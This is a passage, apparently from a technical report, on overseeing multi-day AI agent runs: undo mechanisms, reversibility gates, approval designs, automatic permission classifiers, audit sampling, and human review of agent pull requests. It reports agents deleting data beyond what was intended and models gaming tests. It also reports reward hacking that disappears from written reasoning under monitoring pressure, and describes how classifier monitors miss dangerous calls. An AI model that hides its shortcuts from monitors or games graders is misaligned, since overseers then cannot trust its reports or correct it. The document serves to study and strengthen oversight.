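*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses the same problem in databases, where transactions that take hours or days hold data that shorter ones need. It proposes splitting the long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. The database commits each short transaction as it finishes, so other work can run in between. If the saga cannot finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the part already done.

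Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this idea to teams of agents. They pair every step T with a compensating step C. If step number j fails, the system runs

C(j−1), C(j−2), …, C(1).

If agents have booked a hotel and then a train, and the flight booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the train and then the hotel. This reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, an agent that created a customer account and then charged it has to refund the charge before deleting the account. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so it can work out what a failure affects.

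A saga gives a weaker guarantee than a sandbox that discards its copy, because others can see and use the results of each step before the whole job succeeds. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and a customer may see a charge and a refund on the same statement. On a run of several days, the free cancellation period may also end before a later step fails.

The compensating step can fail too. If a refund request times out, the agent needs an idempotency key or another way to avoid refunding twice. Steps that have no compensating step, such as sending emails, should come last, so that no later step can make them wrong. Compensation alone did badly in the Atomix test because it started only after the emails had gone out.

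### Dropping a database table

To make compensation possible, CoAgent requires developers to write each tool in three parts. `prepare` saves whatever an undo would need, `exec` makes the change, and `reverse` restores the earlier state. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a command that drops a whole database, and the same method works for a single table.

Suppose an agent is tidying up a shop's database and decides that nobody uses the table `old_orders`. The tool would take these steps:

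1. `prepare` saves the table's structure, rows, indexes and access permissions to a file.
2. `exec` runs `DROP TABLE old_orders`.
3. `reverse` rebuilds the table from the file, but only if someone wants it back.

This can still lose data. If another program adds an order after `prepare` has copied the rows and before `exec` drops the table, the file won't contain that order. The tool should block changes to the table during both steps. It should also load the file into a spare database before deleting anything, because a damaged file may go unnoticed until someone needs it.

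Other parts of the database may depend on the table. In the database system PostgreSQL, `DROP TABLE` fails if a view (a saved query) uses the table. Adding `CASCADE` makes PostgreSQL delete the view as well, so `prepare` would have to save the view too.

Suppose a program that creates a nightly report fails at 2 am because the table is gone, and the operator runs `reverse` at 9 am. The table comes back, but someone still has to rerun the report. Any orders that a program tried to add during those seven hours are missing unless the program kept them somewhere else.

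CoAgent deletes the saved file when the agent's session commits. This suits its purpose of resolving conflicts between agents that are still running, but the file will be gone if someone needs the table a week later. For a multi-day run, the harness should keep the file for at least as long as it keeps checkpoints.

PostgreSQL also lets the agent drop the table inside a transaction, check the results and cancel the transaction with `ROLLBACK`. This needs no saved file, but any other program that uses the table has to wait until the transaction ends. The method is therefore fine for an automatic check that takes two seconds, but not for a review by a person the next morning. It also depends on the database, since MySQL commits the drop immediately, even inside a transaction.

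Writing three parts for every tool takes work, so CoAgent gives the job to a separate agent that may read the target system but not change it. Over 71 server-repair tasks, this agent built 25 tools, including 12 that made changes, and found a working undo for each of those 12. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, while agents using an ordinary command line solved 45. Payments and external emails have no possible `reverse`, so CoAgent delays them until every agent earlier in its fixed order has committed.

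### Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

A harness needs to identify which actions it can undo before it selects which to allow. Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting actions into five classes. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved earlier state | Editing a private file with a saved copy | Go ahead, then report it |
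| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Making a refundable booking | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Publishing a private document | Never without explicit authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have permission to write that state back without anyone's help. And nobody outside can have seen the changed state or acted on it. PocketOS's lost volume did not meet the second condition, because only Railway could restore its disaster backup.

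The class depends on both the tool and the setup around it. Waghmare and Sufi put a general tool for changing SQLite databases in R4, because its changes are final by the time it returns. An operator can lower such an action to R1 by saving the earlier state first, if the other conditions hold. The harness must confirm the saved copy before the call. If saving fails, the action returns to its original class. The user's browser can also matter. In one experiment, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

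Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It places 333 in R0 (tools that change nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (the irreversible class). R4 therefore contains more than half of the 203 tools that change anything.

The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Some of the disagreement came from unclear boundaries, such as whether an automatic notification to outsiders makes a change irreversible. MCP lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but classes derived from these marks differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared.

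Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks to see how often a gate based on these classes would interrupt people. In 949 of the runs, the data contained planted malicious instructions. The gate required approval for any action in R2 or above. It also raised an action to R4 if the agent had already read data and the action could send data to an unapproved destination. The table compares this gate with two simpler rules, using the 1,209 runs without an attack and 29 identifiable harmful actions from successful attacks.

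| Rule | Approval requests in ordinary runs | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Reversibility gate | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The gate made nine more approval requests than a rule requiring approval for every change, probably because few changes count as restorable, so letting R1 actions through makes little difference. A version that saved copies of files before adding text to them made only one fewer request in ordinary runs.

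The gate caught more attacks than the simpler rule, but all 11 additional actions involved fetching web pages, which can leak data through the address the agent requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these fetches as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18, the same number as the simpler rule. The improvement therefore came from checking where data could go, not whether actions could be undone.

The 1,904 requests are 22% of the agent's calls in ordinary runs. At that rate, the three-day run with 12,960 calls would produce about 2,800 requests. A coding agent whose changes stay in a sandbox would need far fewer, but a gate designed for short tasks could still be badly suited to a long one.

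### Searching for an undo before acting

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a system that, before an agent changes anything, looks for a sequence of tool calls that could reverse the change, given the current data. A person first has to list which tools undo which others, and under what conditions.

Each step in the undo sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores w, the list author's confidence that it works. A reversal that depends on a condition scores w if the condition currently holds and 0 otherwise. A step that only compensates for the change scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions score 0. The sequence as a whole gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the original action if that score is below 0.80. For example, with a confidence of 0.9, a loss of 0.1 gives 0.81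 and POLAR allows the action, while a loss of 0.2 gives 0.72 and POLAR blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 runs for each combination of model and business. POLAR improved average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks. The two strongest models lost more than 0.20 on the shop tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have requested legitimately.

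A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may do better simply by making fewer, so the search itself may not have caused the gains. In a further airline test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues removed most of the undo rules, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The model gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set. POLAR also never carried out the undo sequences it found, so the experiment does not show whether they would have worked.

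### Backups, delayed deletion and narrow access rights

Atomix, POLAR and the reversibility classes rely on someone describing an action correctly in advance. An agent that runs its own scripts will eventually do something nobody described. Some older protections work regardless of how the harness classifies an action.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it with its credentials. Ideally, a separate system fetches the data using a credential that never appears on the agent's machine. If the agent's machine has to upload the backups, its credential should allow it to add files but not to overwrite or delete them. Some storage services can lock a file until a set date, so that even an administrator can't remove it early. A standby database that copies every change within seconds also copies deletions, so it can't replace a backup. Backups can fail without anyone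 noticing, as Mastiff's did, so someone should regularly try restoring one.

A delay before deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, should last through the whole run and the review that follows. A seven-day delay leaves at least four days after a three-day run to recover anything the agent deleted, even in the first minute of the run. The agent's credentials must not allow it to shorten or skip the delay.

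The agent in the earlier example could have had `old_orders` renamed to `old_orders_delete_in_january` instead of dropping it. If the nightly report then failed, the table could be renamed back in a moment, without relying on a saved file that might be missing rows. A small program running under a different account could rename the table and delete it a month later, so the agent's account wouldn't need permission to drop tables. Delayed deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites data, unless the service also keeps old versions. It also uses extra storage, and privacy law may require some personal data to be deleted sooner.

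Narrow access rights prevent some mistakes. If a database account can only read ten tables and add rows to one, an agent that uses it can't drop a table, whatever its scripts contain. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend such limits even for agents that run under Atomix. The operator has to check everything a credential permits. PocketOS's token for managing web domains, for example, could also delete volumes. Credentials that the agent isn't meant to use should not be in files it can read.

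An agent that migrates a database needs permission to change tables. The operator can limit that permission to the tables involved and withdraw it when that part of the job is finished. Until then the agent can still damage those tables, so backups have to be in place before the operator grants access.

Limiting an agent's permissions matters most for external effects such as payments and emails. A limit of €500 a day on the agent's payment account caps the loss at €1,500 over three days, however many payments are wrong. An email account can let the agent write drafts but not send them, though this works only if someone has time to read the drafts.

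## Approvals and audits while the agent is working

A person can review an agent's drafts before approving them to go out. A harness can also require approval for every tool call or only for risky ones, or stop the agent at planned points, and the agent can raise questions itself. Approvals take a person's time and delay the run, so most multi-day runs also need checks that work while the agent continues.

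### Four ways to involve a person

The table uses the earlier three-day run of 12,960 tool calls.

| Design | Requests in three days | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every call | 12,960 | Those the person approves without reading |
| Approving by risk | About 100 to 2,800 | Dangerous calls that look routine |
| Approving at milestones | Perhaps ten | Sudden damage between milestones |
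| Answering the agent's questions | Depends on the agent | Mistakes the agent doesn't suspect |

Approving every call would take a person 36 hours, as long as reading the whole log, and the agent could do nothing while that person slept.

The number of approval requests under a risk-based rule depends on which actions count as risky. If the agent needed approval only for irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimates are 0.8% of the total, it would make about 104 requests, or one every 42 minutes. The reversibility gate in the previous section also stops changes that are possible but hard to undo, so the agent would make a request about every 93 seconds.

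Many developers like agents to check in at milestones. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. With so small a sample, the true share preferring milestones could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. In a 48-person study that *Hedwig* cites, 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints to confirming everything at the end. Both studies measured what people prefer, which may not be what catches mistakes.

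Some evidence suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

A database migration could have milestones after the agent writes its plan, after it tests the migration on a copy, and before it switches customers to the new system. These would not have saved PocketOS's volume, because the agent decided to delete it between planned steps. Milestones therefore need to be combined with a risk-based rule.

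Agents also stop by themselves. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code turns, Anthropic found that Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to request approval. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent asks only if it recognises that something is uncertain. Craig's agent took the junctions for ordinary folders, so it had no apparent reason to ask.

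Shukla and colleagues' own coding agent, also called Hedwig, combines these designs. It enforces fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, and uses the developer's past decisions to learn when else to ask. Low-risk actions go ahead silently, medium-risk ones go ahead with a note for later inspection, and the rest wait for an answer. The agent can also ask about design choices.

In a small test with 11 write operations, a model acting as judge labeled four as ones a cautious developer would want to approve. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written into an instruction file, asked about two of the four and no others. For a permissive developer, Hedwig made four unnecessary requests and Claude Code made none. The developers' histories were synthetic, so the test doesn't show how well Hedwig learns from real people. If someone approves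 nearly everything without reading it, a system that learns from approvals will ask less often, even though those approvals don't show that the actions were acceptable.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

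Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The analysis covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

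The study also examined 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, which suggests that long, difficult runs get less supervision per call.

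Claude assigned these labels. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Claude also couldn't reliably distinguish real work from tests. The data come from a single provider, and Anthropic could not link the calls into complete runs, so the study can't show how many multi-day runs had no supervision.

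Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic then made an automatic reviewer, called auto mode, the default on most of its individual and team plans, so the product has changed since the February percentages.

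### How automatic reviewers decide

Claude Code's auto mode lets a second model make most of the approval decisions that a person used to make. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tool calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which users can review through version control. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to the second model, a classifier that allows or blocks each one. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block a call, it reasons through the call before making the decision final.

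The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

This protection leaves the classifier with less information. For instance, it could not have learned from a folder listing that Craig's test environment contained junctions. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier some facts from outside the conversation, such as the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work.

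More than twenty default rules describe actions to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage and searching for usable access tokens. An agent whose action is blocked receives the reason and can try a safer approach.

Cursor's reviewer works similarly but can inspect the project's files. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the example of `python script.py`, which might be safe or dangerous depending on the script. Cursor's classifier can open the file before deciding. That would help with a badly written cleanup script, but it also means instructions planted in a file could reach the classifier.

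All the figures below come from the vendors.

| Measure | Claude Code auto mode | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 | Not reported |
| Dangerous calls allowed | 17% of 52 real cases; 11% of 1,053 planted commands | Not reported |
| Reviewed calls blocked | Not reported | About 4% |
| Sessions affected | About 10% had a block, at one customer | About 7% of chats interrupted the user |

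Cursor's figures show that its reviewer rarely interrupts people, but this would also be true of a reviewer that approved everything. The figures don't measure how many dangerous actions Cursor's reviewer allows.

Auto mode's 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared Git history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

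Few people review permission requests carefully. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each did a coding task in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had rejected.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had none of their own data to lose, so people guarding a company's database might do better. Still, the gap is large enough that routinely clicking "approve" looks like weak protection.

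Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

### What the approver needs to see

An approval request should show what an action will do, because the command alone may not reveal it. If an agent asks to run `cleanup.sh`, the person approving it needs to know what the script deletes. In Craig's test environment, a trial run that followed the junctions without deleting anything could have listed about 55,550 files, 48,218 of them outside the folder being cleared.

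The harness should therefore work out the effects and put them in the request:

- the exact files, rows or accounts affected, after following links and expanding shortcuts such as `~/`
- whether they belong to a test system or a live one
- which credential the agent will use and what else that credential permits
- where the saved copy is, and whether anyone has tested it
- what the agent will do if the answer is no

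The agent's own explanation can be useful, but it belongs in a separate, labelled field. An agent that has misunderstood a folder will describe it wrongly, and a persuasive explanation can mislead both people and classifiers.

The request should also give the reason for the interruption. Shukla and colleagues' agent explains what triggered each check-in, and its end-of-session summary separates check-ins triggered by a rule from those the agent raised itself. This helps because the two kinds often need different answers. When a rule about deletions triggers a check-in, the user has to decide whether to allow the deletion, while an agent choosing between two database designs needs to know what the user wants.

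A person who approves an action needs to know what the approval covers. Approving the deletion of one table shouldn't permit the agent to delete similar tables for the rest of the run. The safest default is for each approval to cover one exact call and expire if the affected data changes before the call runs.

### When nobody answers

Suppose a person answers questions for eight hours a day and an agent's questions arrive at random times. Two thirds of them will arrive outside those hours and wait eight hours on average. Across all questions, the average wait is

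2/3 × 8 hours ≈ 5 hours 20 minutes.

Three such questions, one after another, would take up 16 hours of a three-day run if the agent did nothing else while it waited. A better harness queues each question, blocks only the steps that depend on the answer, and lets the agent continue with the rest.

If the agent has no work left that doesn't depend on the approval, the harness can save a checkpoint and pause. It could also treat silence as a refusal and let the agent look for a safer approach. Treating silence as approval is reasonable only for changes that the harness can undo by itself, and those seldom need approval.

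Claude Code has a fallback designed for attended sessions that can end a long run. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If the agent is running without an interface, there is nobody to ask, so Claude Code ends the process.

If the classifier reviewed every call in the example run and wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, it would block about 52 harmless calls. The run would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls, or nearly 28 hours. Many calls skip the classifier, but even if it reviewed only 40% of all calls, the run would still reach the limit on average. An operator who plans to leave such an agent alone for three days should make sure something saves its state and raises an alarm when the process ends.

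If an agent takes a website offline and then waits for permission to update its database, the site may stay down all night. The harness should therefore get every approval for such a sequence before the agent takes the first step.

The agent can predict some of its questions, so while someone is still at work it can list the credentials it will need and the choices it expects to face. The operator can also schedule a milestone for the end of each working day. When an answer arrives hours later, the harness should recheck the data before acting on the answer, as it would after any long pause.

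### Testing progress during the run

Approvals cover actions that someone or something has recognised as risky. An audit looks for mistakes among the calls that went ahead. Auditing during the run helps because old mistakes are harder to undo. If audits run every eight hours and the next one catches a mistake, it is at most eight hours and 1,440 calls old. A system that keeps its checkpoints for 24 hours would still have one from before the mistake. In the earlier example, nobody noticed the corrupted table for 60 hours, so no clean checkpoint was left.

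The easiest way to audit an agent is with a program that tests its results at regular intervals. Suppose an agent is rounding 100,000 prices to whole cents, and its script always rounds down. Each price looks nearly right, and the project's ordinary tests may pass. But rounding down loses half a cent per price on average, so the total falls by about €500. Rounding to the nearest cent would usually change the total by only about a euro, because the errors mostly cancel out. A program that compares the totals before and after rounding would expose the mistake within minutes.

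Such a test catches only the errors its author thought of. For example, if the agent assigned the right prices to the wrong products, the total would be unchanged.

The agent may also satisfy the test without doing the work properly, which researchers call task gaming. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's tendency to do this depends on what it believes about oversight and about the grader's ability. The tests should run under a separate account, where the agent can't edit them and preferably can't read them. The problem may be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

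### Finding five harmful calls among 12,960

Suppose that 5 of the 12,960 calls in the example run are harmful and that no test has caught them. An auditor could pick 1% of the calls at random, about 130, and read them in 22 minutes at ten seconds each. Each harmful call has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

Reading more calls helps, but slowly.

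| Share of calls read | Reading time | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 minutes | 5% |
| 10% | 3.6 hours | 41% |
| 45% | 16 hours | 95% |

Even these figures assume that the auditor recognises every harmful call they review. An auditor who recognised only half of them would find one in the 1% sample about 2.5% of the time.

Random sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 1% of all calls were harmful, the same 130-call sample would include at least one harmful call about 73% of the time. Finding none would be reasonable evidence that fewer than 2.3% of the calls were harmful, but that could still mean up to about 300 harmful calls in this run.

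A second model can read the whole log. If it had the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode, missing 17% of harmful calls and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones, it would flag about four of the five harmful calls and 52 harmless ones. At two minutes each, a person could review all the flagged calls in under two hours. That is half the time it takes to read a random tenth of the log, and the person would be far more likely to find a harmful call.

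Those error rates come from different sets of calls, though, and a model's misses are probably related. If it misreads an early instruction as permission to delete old invoices, it may miss all five deletions for the same reason. Using a different model from the agent's may help, since two copies of the same model are more likely to make the same mistake.

An auditor can also choose which calls to review by what they could affect, such as the 130 or so that used a credential for an outside service. If all five harmful calls were in that group, the auditor would see them all in the same 22 minutes it takes to review a random 1%.

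Random sampling is still useful for checking these more selective methods. The auditor can sample from the calls that the second model passed and the filters left out. A single harmful call in that sample would be a reason to stop trusting those methods and freeze the run.

### Why written reasoning is incomplete evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can search this text for signs of trouble. For example, an agent might write that it will make a test pass by changing the expected answer. But finding no such remark is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

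Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what can happen when training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions.

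The model didn't mention the shortcut in its reasoning in 11.2% of the hacks at the start and 36.4% at the end. A monitor that relied entirely on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed at least these hacks. The model's behaviour was getting worse, but the drop in hacking-related words would have made it seem to improve.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as common at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty trained the model to leave such remarks out. It is one small run, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

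A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete without a known penalty. At the start of Google's run, the reasoning already did not mention more than a tenth of the hacks. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised the same concern about models that show their reasoning.

Auto mode's classifier avoids the problem by ignoring the agent's reasoning and judging its tool calls. It can catch a harmful action that the agent never explained, but not a harmful plan while each step looks innocent. An audit should use both the reasoning and the tool calls. A suspicious remark in the reasoning gives the auditor a good place to start, but even without one, the auditor has to check the tool calls and their results.

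## How human review changes as agent work accumulates

Coding agents usually submit their work as pull requests, and the reviewer may be the first person to read the code. Someone who works with agents every day will soon have reviewed dozens of pull requests, with more waiting. If they check later ones less carefully, more of the mistakes missed by approvals and audits during the run will reach the main branch.

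### More approvals, fewer comments

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. The study compared the early and later reviews of the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The 11,429 reviews date from January to July 2025.

| Measure | Early | Late | Periods compared |
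|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |
| Median wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

The tenths pool everyone's reviews, so the busiest reviewers count most. With every reviewer weighted equally, approval rose by 6.1 percentage points from the first half of each reviewer's reviews to the second. Over that span, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

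The wait runs from the opening of the pull request to the review, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. It still matters for recovery, because a mistake found in review takes longer to undo if the agent has kept building on the unreviewed code. An agent that makes a call every 20 seconds makes about 700 calls in 3.9 hours and 2,430 in 13.5 hours.

### Habituation, better code or a longer queue

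Habituation means that people react less to something they have encountered many times without harm. Yu and colleagues consider it the best explanation, but they discuss two others. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserves more trust, or a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approving.

The reviewers became more lenient only toward agents' code. In January 2025, they approved agents' code less often than people's code from the same repositories (30.7% against 37.8% of reviews). By June they approved agents' code about ten points more often, while the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%. These rates describe the group as a whole, not each reviewer.

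Part of the rise could be a correction, because many people start out suspicious. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. Reviewers also don't favour agents everywhere. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests that went to the same maintainers in five repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of people's. Almost all the agents' requests came from one agent, Devin.

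Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Each model predicted approval from the date and how many pull requests from agents the person had already reviewed. Experience made approval more likely for 65% of reviewers, while the date had almost no effect on average. If agents had improved steadily for everyone, the date should have mattered more. But a person's experience and the date always rise together, and a median of 17 reviews per person is little data for separating their effects. Experience could also improve the code itself, since a reviewer who assigns the agent's tasks may learn to describe them better.

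The pull requests did not get smaller, so size does not explain the rise in approval, though their quality may have changed. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, 8.7 to 9.8 points. This fits a change in the reviewers better than an upgrade to one product, but all the main agents received updates during 2025, which could also explain the rise.

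The strongest evidence for habituation is that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their commenting most (correlation −0.56). Yu and colleagues interpret this as reviewers inspecting the code less. But better code would produce the same pattern, because it gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on.

The approval rate has a similar weakness because it counts reviews, not pull requests. If a reviewer comments three times on one pull request and then approves it, the approval rate for that request is one in four. If the reviewer comments only once before approving the next, the rate is one in two, even though the reviewer approved both.

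There is less evidence that workload explains the change. How long a pull request waited was almost unrelated to whether the reviewer approved it, but busy reviewers may still have rushed through old and new requests alike.

The study didn't measure how many faults the code contained, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If agents' code had a third fewer faults by July, a 22% drop in comments would be smaller than the drop in faults, and reviewers may even have become more thorough. If the number of faults stayed the same, reviewers were probably missing more of them. The data are also from 2025, and the agents studied are now more than a year old.

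### Why code you didn't write is harder to check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers into themes.

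Most of the developers rarely watched an agent work and instead put their effort into planning the task and reviewing the result. Reviewing was difficult because programmers come to understand code by writing it, and the developers had to build that understanding from scratch by reading. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time working out where to make a change as small as adjusting a font size.

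Each round of corrections adds review work. An agent asked to fix one fault may also change code elsewhere, so a careful reviewer has to reread everything. A 1,000-line change with three rounds of corrections can mean reading 4,000 lines. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 GitHub review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

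The developers had found four ways to save time:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

Each is reasonable for a low-stakes prototype, and several developers said they reviewed such work less strictly. But each fails in a predictable situation. The plan for Craig's file repair was presumably sound, since the damage came from how a cleanup script treated junctions. Tests can miss faults like the wrongly rounded prices. And reviewers substitute trust for knowledge where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier,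 found that the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

Interviews with 17 people can't show how common these shortcuts are. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues say made review easier. A reviewer who comes back to three days of work has more reason to skim than those developers did.

### How much agents' code goes in without review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev and found that 61.4% got no review, which is the most quoted figure. It includes rejected pull requests, so it is not the share merged without review. It also counts reviews by other agents as reviews. People visibly took part in only 15.9% of all the pull requests.

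The choice of repositories explains much of this. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in about 30% of each kind.

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found that the gap in human review between pull requests written with and without an agent was much larger among merged requests than rejected ones. Of the merged requests that a person opened with an agent's help, 79% received no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those written without an agent. The share rose to 87% for contributors with no earlier code in the project, although newcomers who worked without an agent got more reviews than any other group. When an agent opened the pull request from its own account, only 1.7% of merges lacked human feedback. A person's name on the request may reassure maintainers, even if that person has barely read the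 code.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected pull requests from 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, compared with 14% for pull requests written by people.

| Source | What it counts | Agents' code | People's code |
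|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | All pull requests with no visible human part in the review, same repositories | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged with no feedback from another person | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026 | Merged with no human review | About 12% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, whole period | Merged with nobody involved except the author, average per project | 74.6% | 52.0% |

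The 12% is the best current figure for code that no person visibly reviewed, but a reviewer can be the same person who started the agent. Over the whole period, that person was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agents' pull requests in the average project. This counts as independent review if the agent is considered the author, but not if the agent is considered a tool, because then the person has approved their own code.

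Agarwal and colleagues point out that their trend is the opposite of habituation. Both findings could be true, because one study measures whether a review happens and the other measures what happens during it. Projects may be reviewing more of the agents' code while individual reviewers look at each piece less closely.

Projects also choose which changes to merge without review. Among projects that merged some code unreviewed, 25% of agents' pull requests for bug fixes and 69% of those for tests went in without review. Customers never run the tests, but developers who accept passing tests as proof that code works rely on them heavily.

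These figures cover only visible activity in public repositories, and a maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), only one of 167 merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex showed human feedback or corrections, compared with 29 of 49 from GitHub's Copilot. Codex users may well have checked the work before opening the pull request.

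### Descriptions that don't match the code

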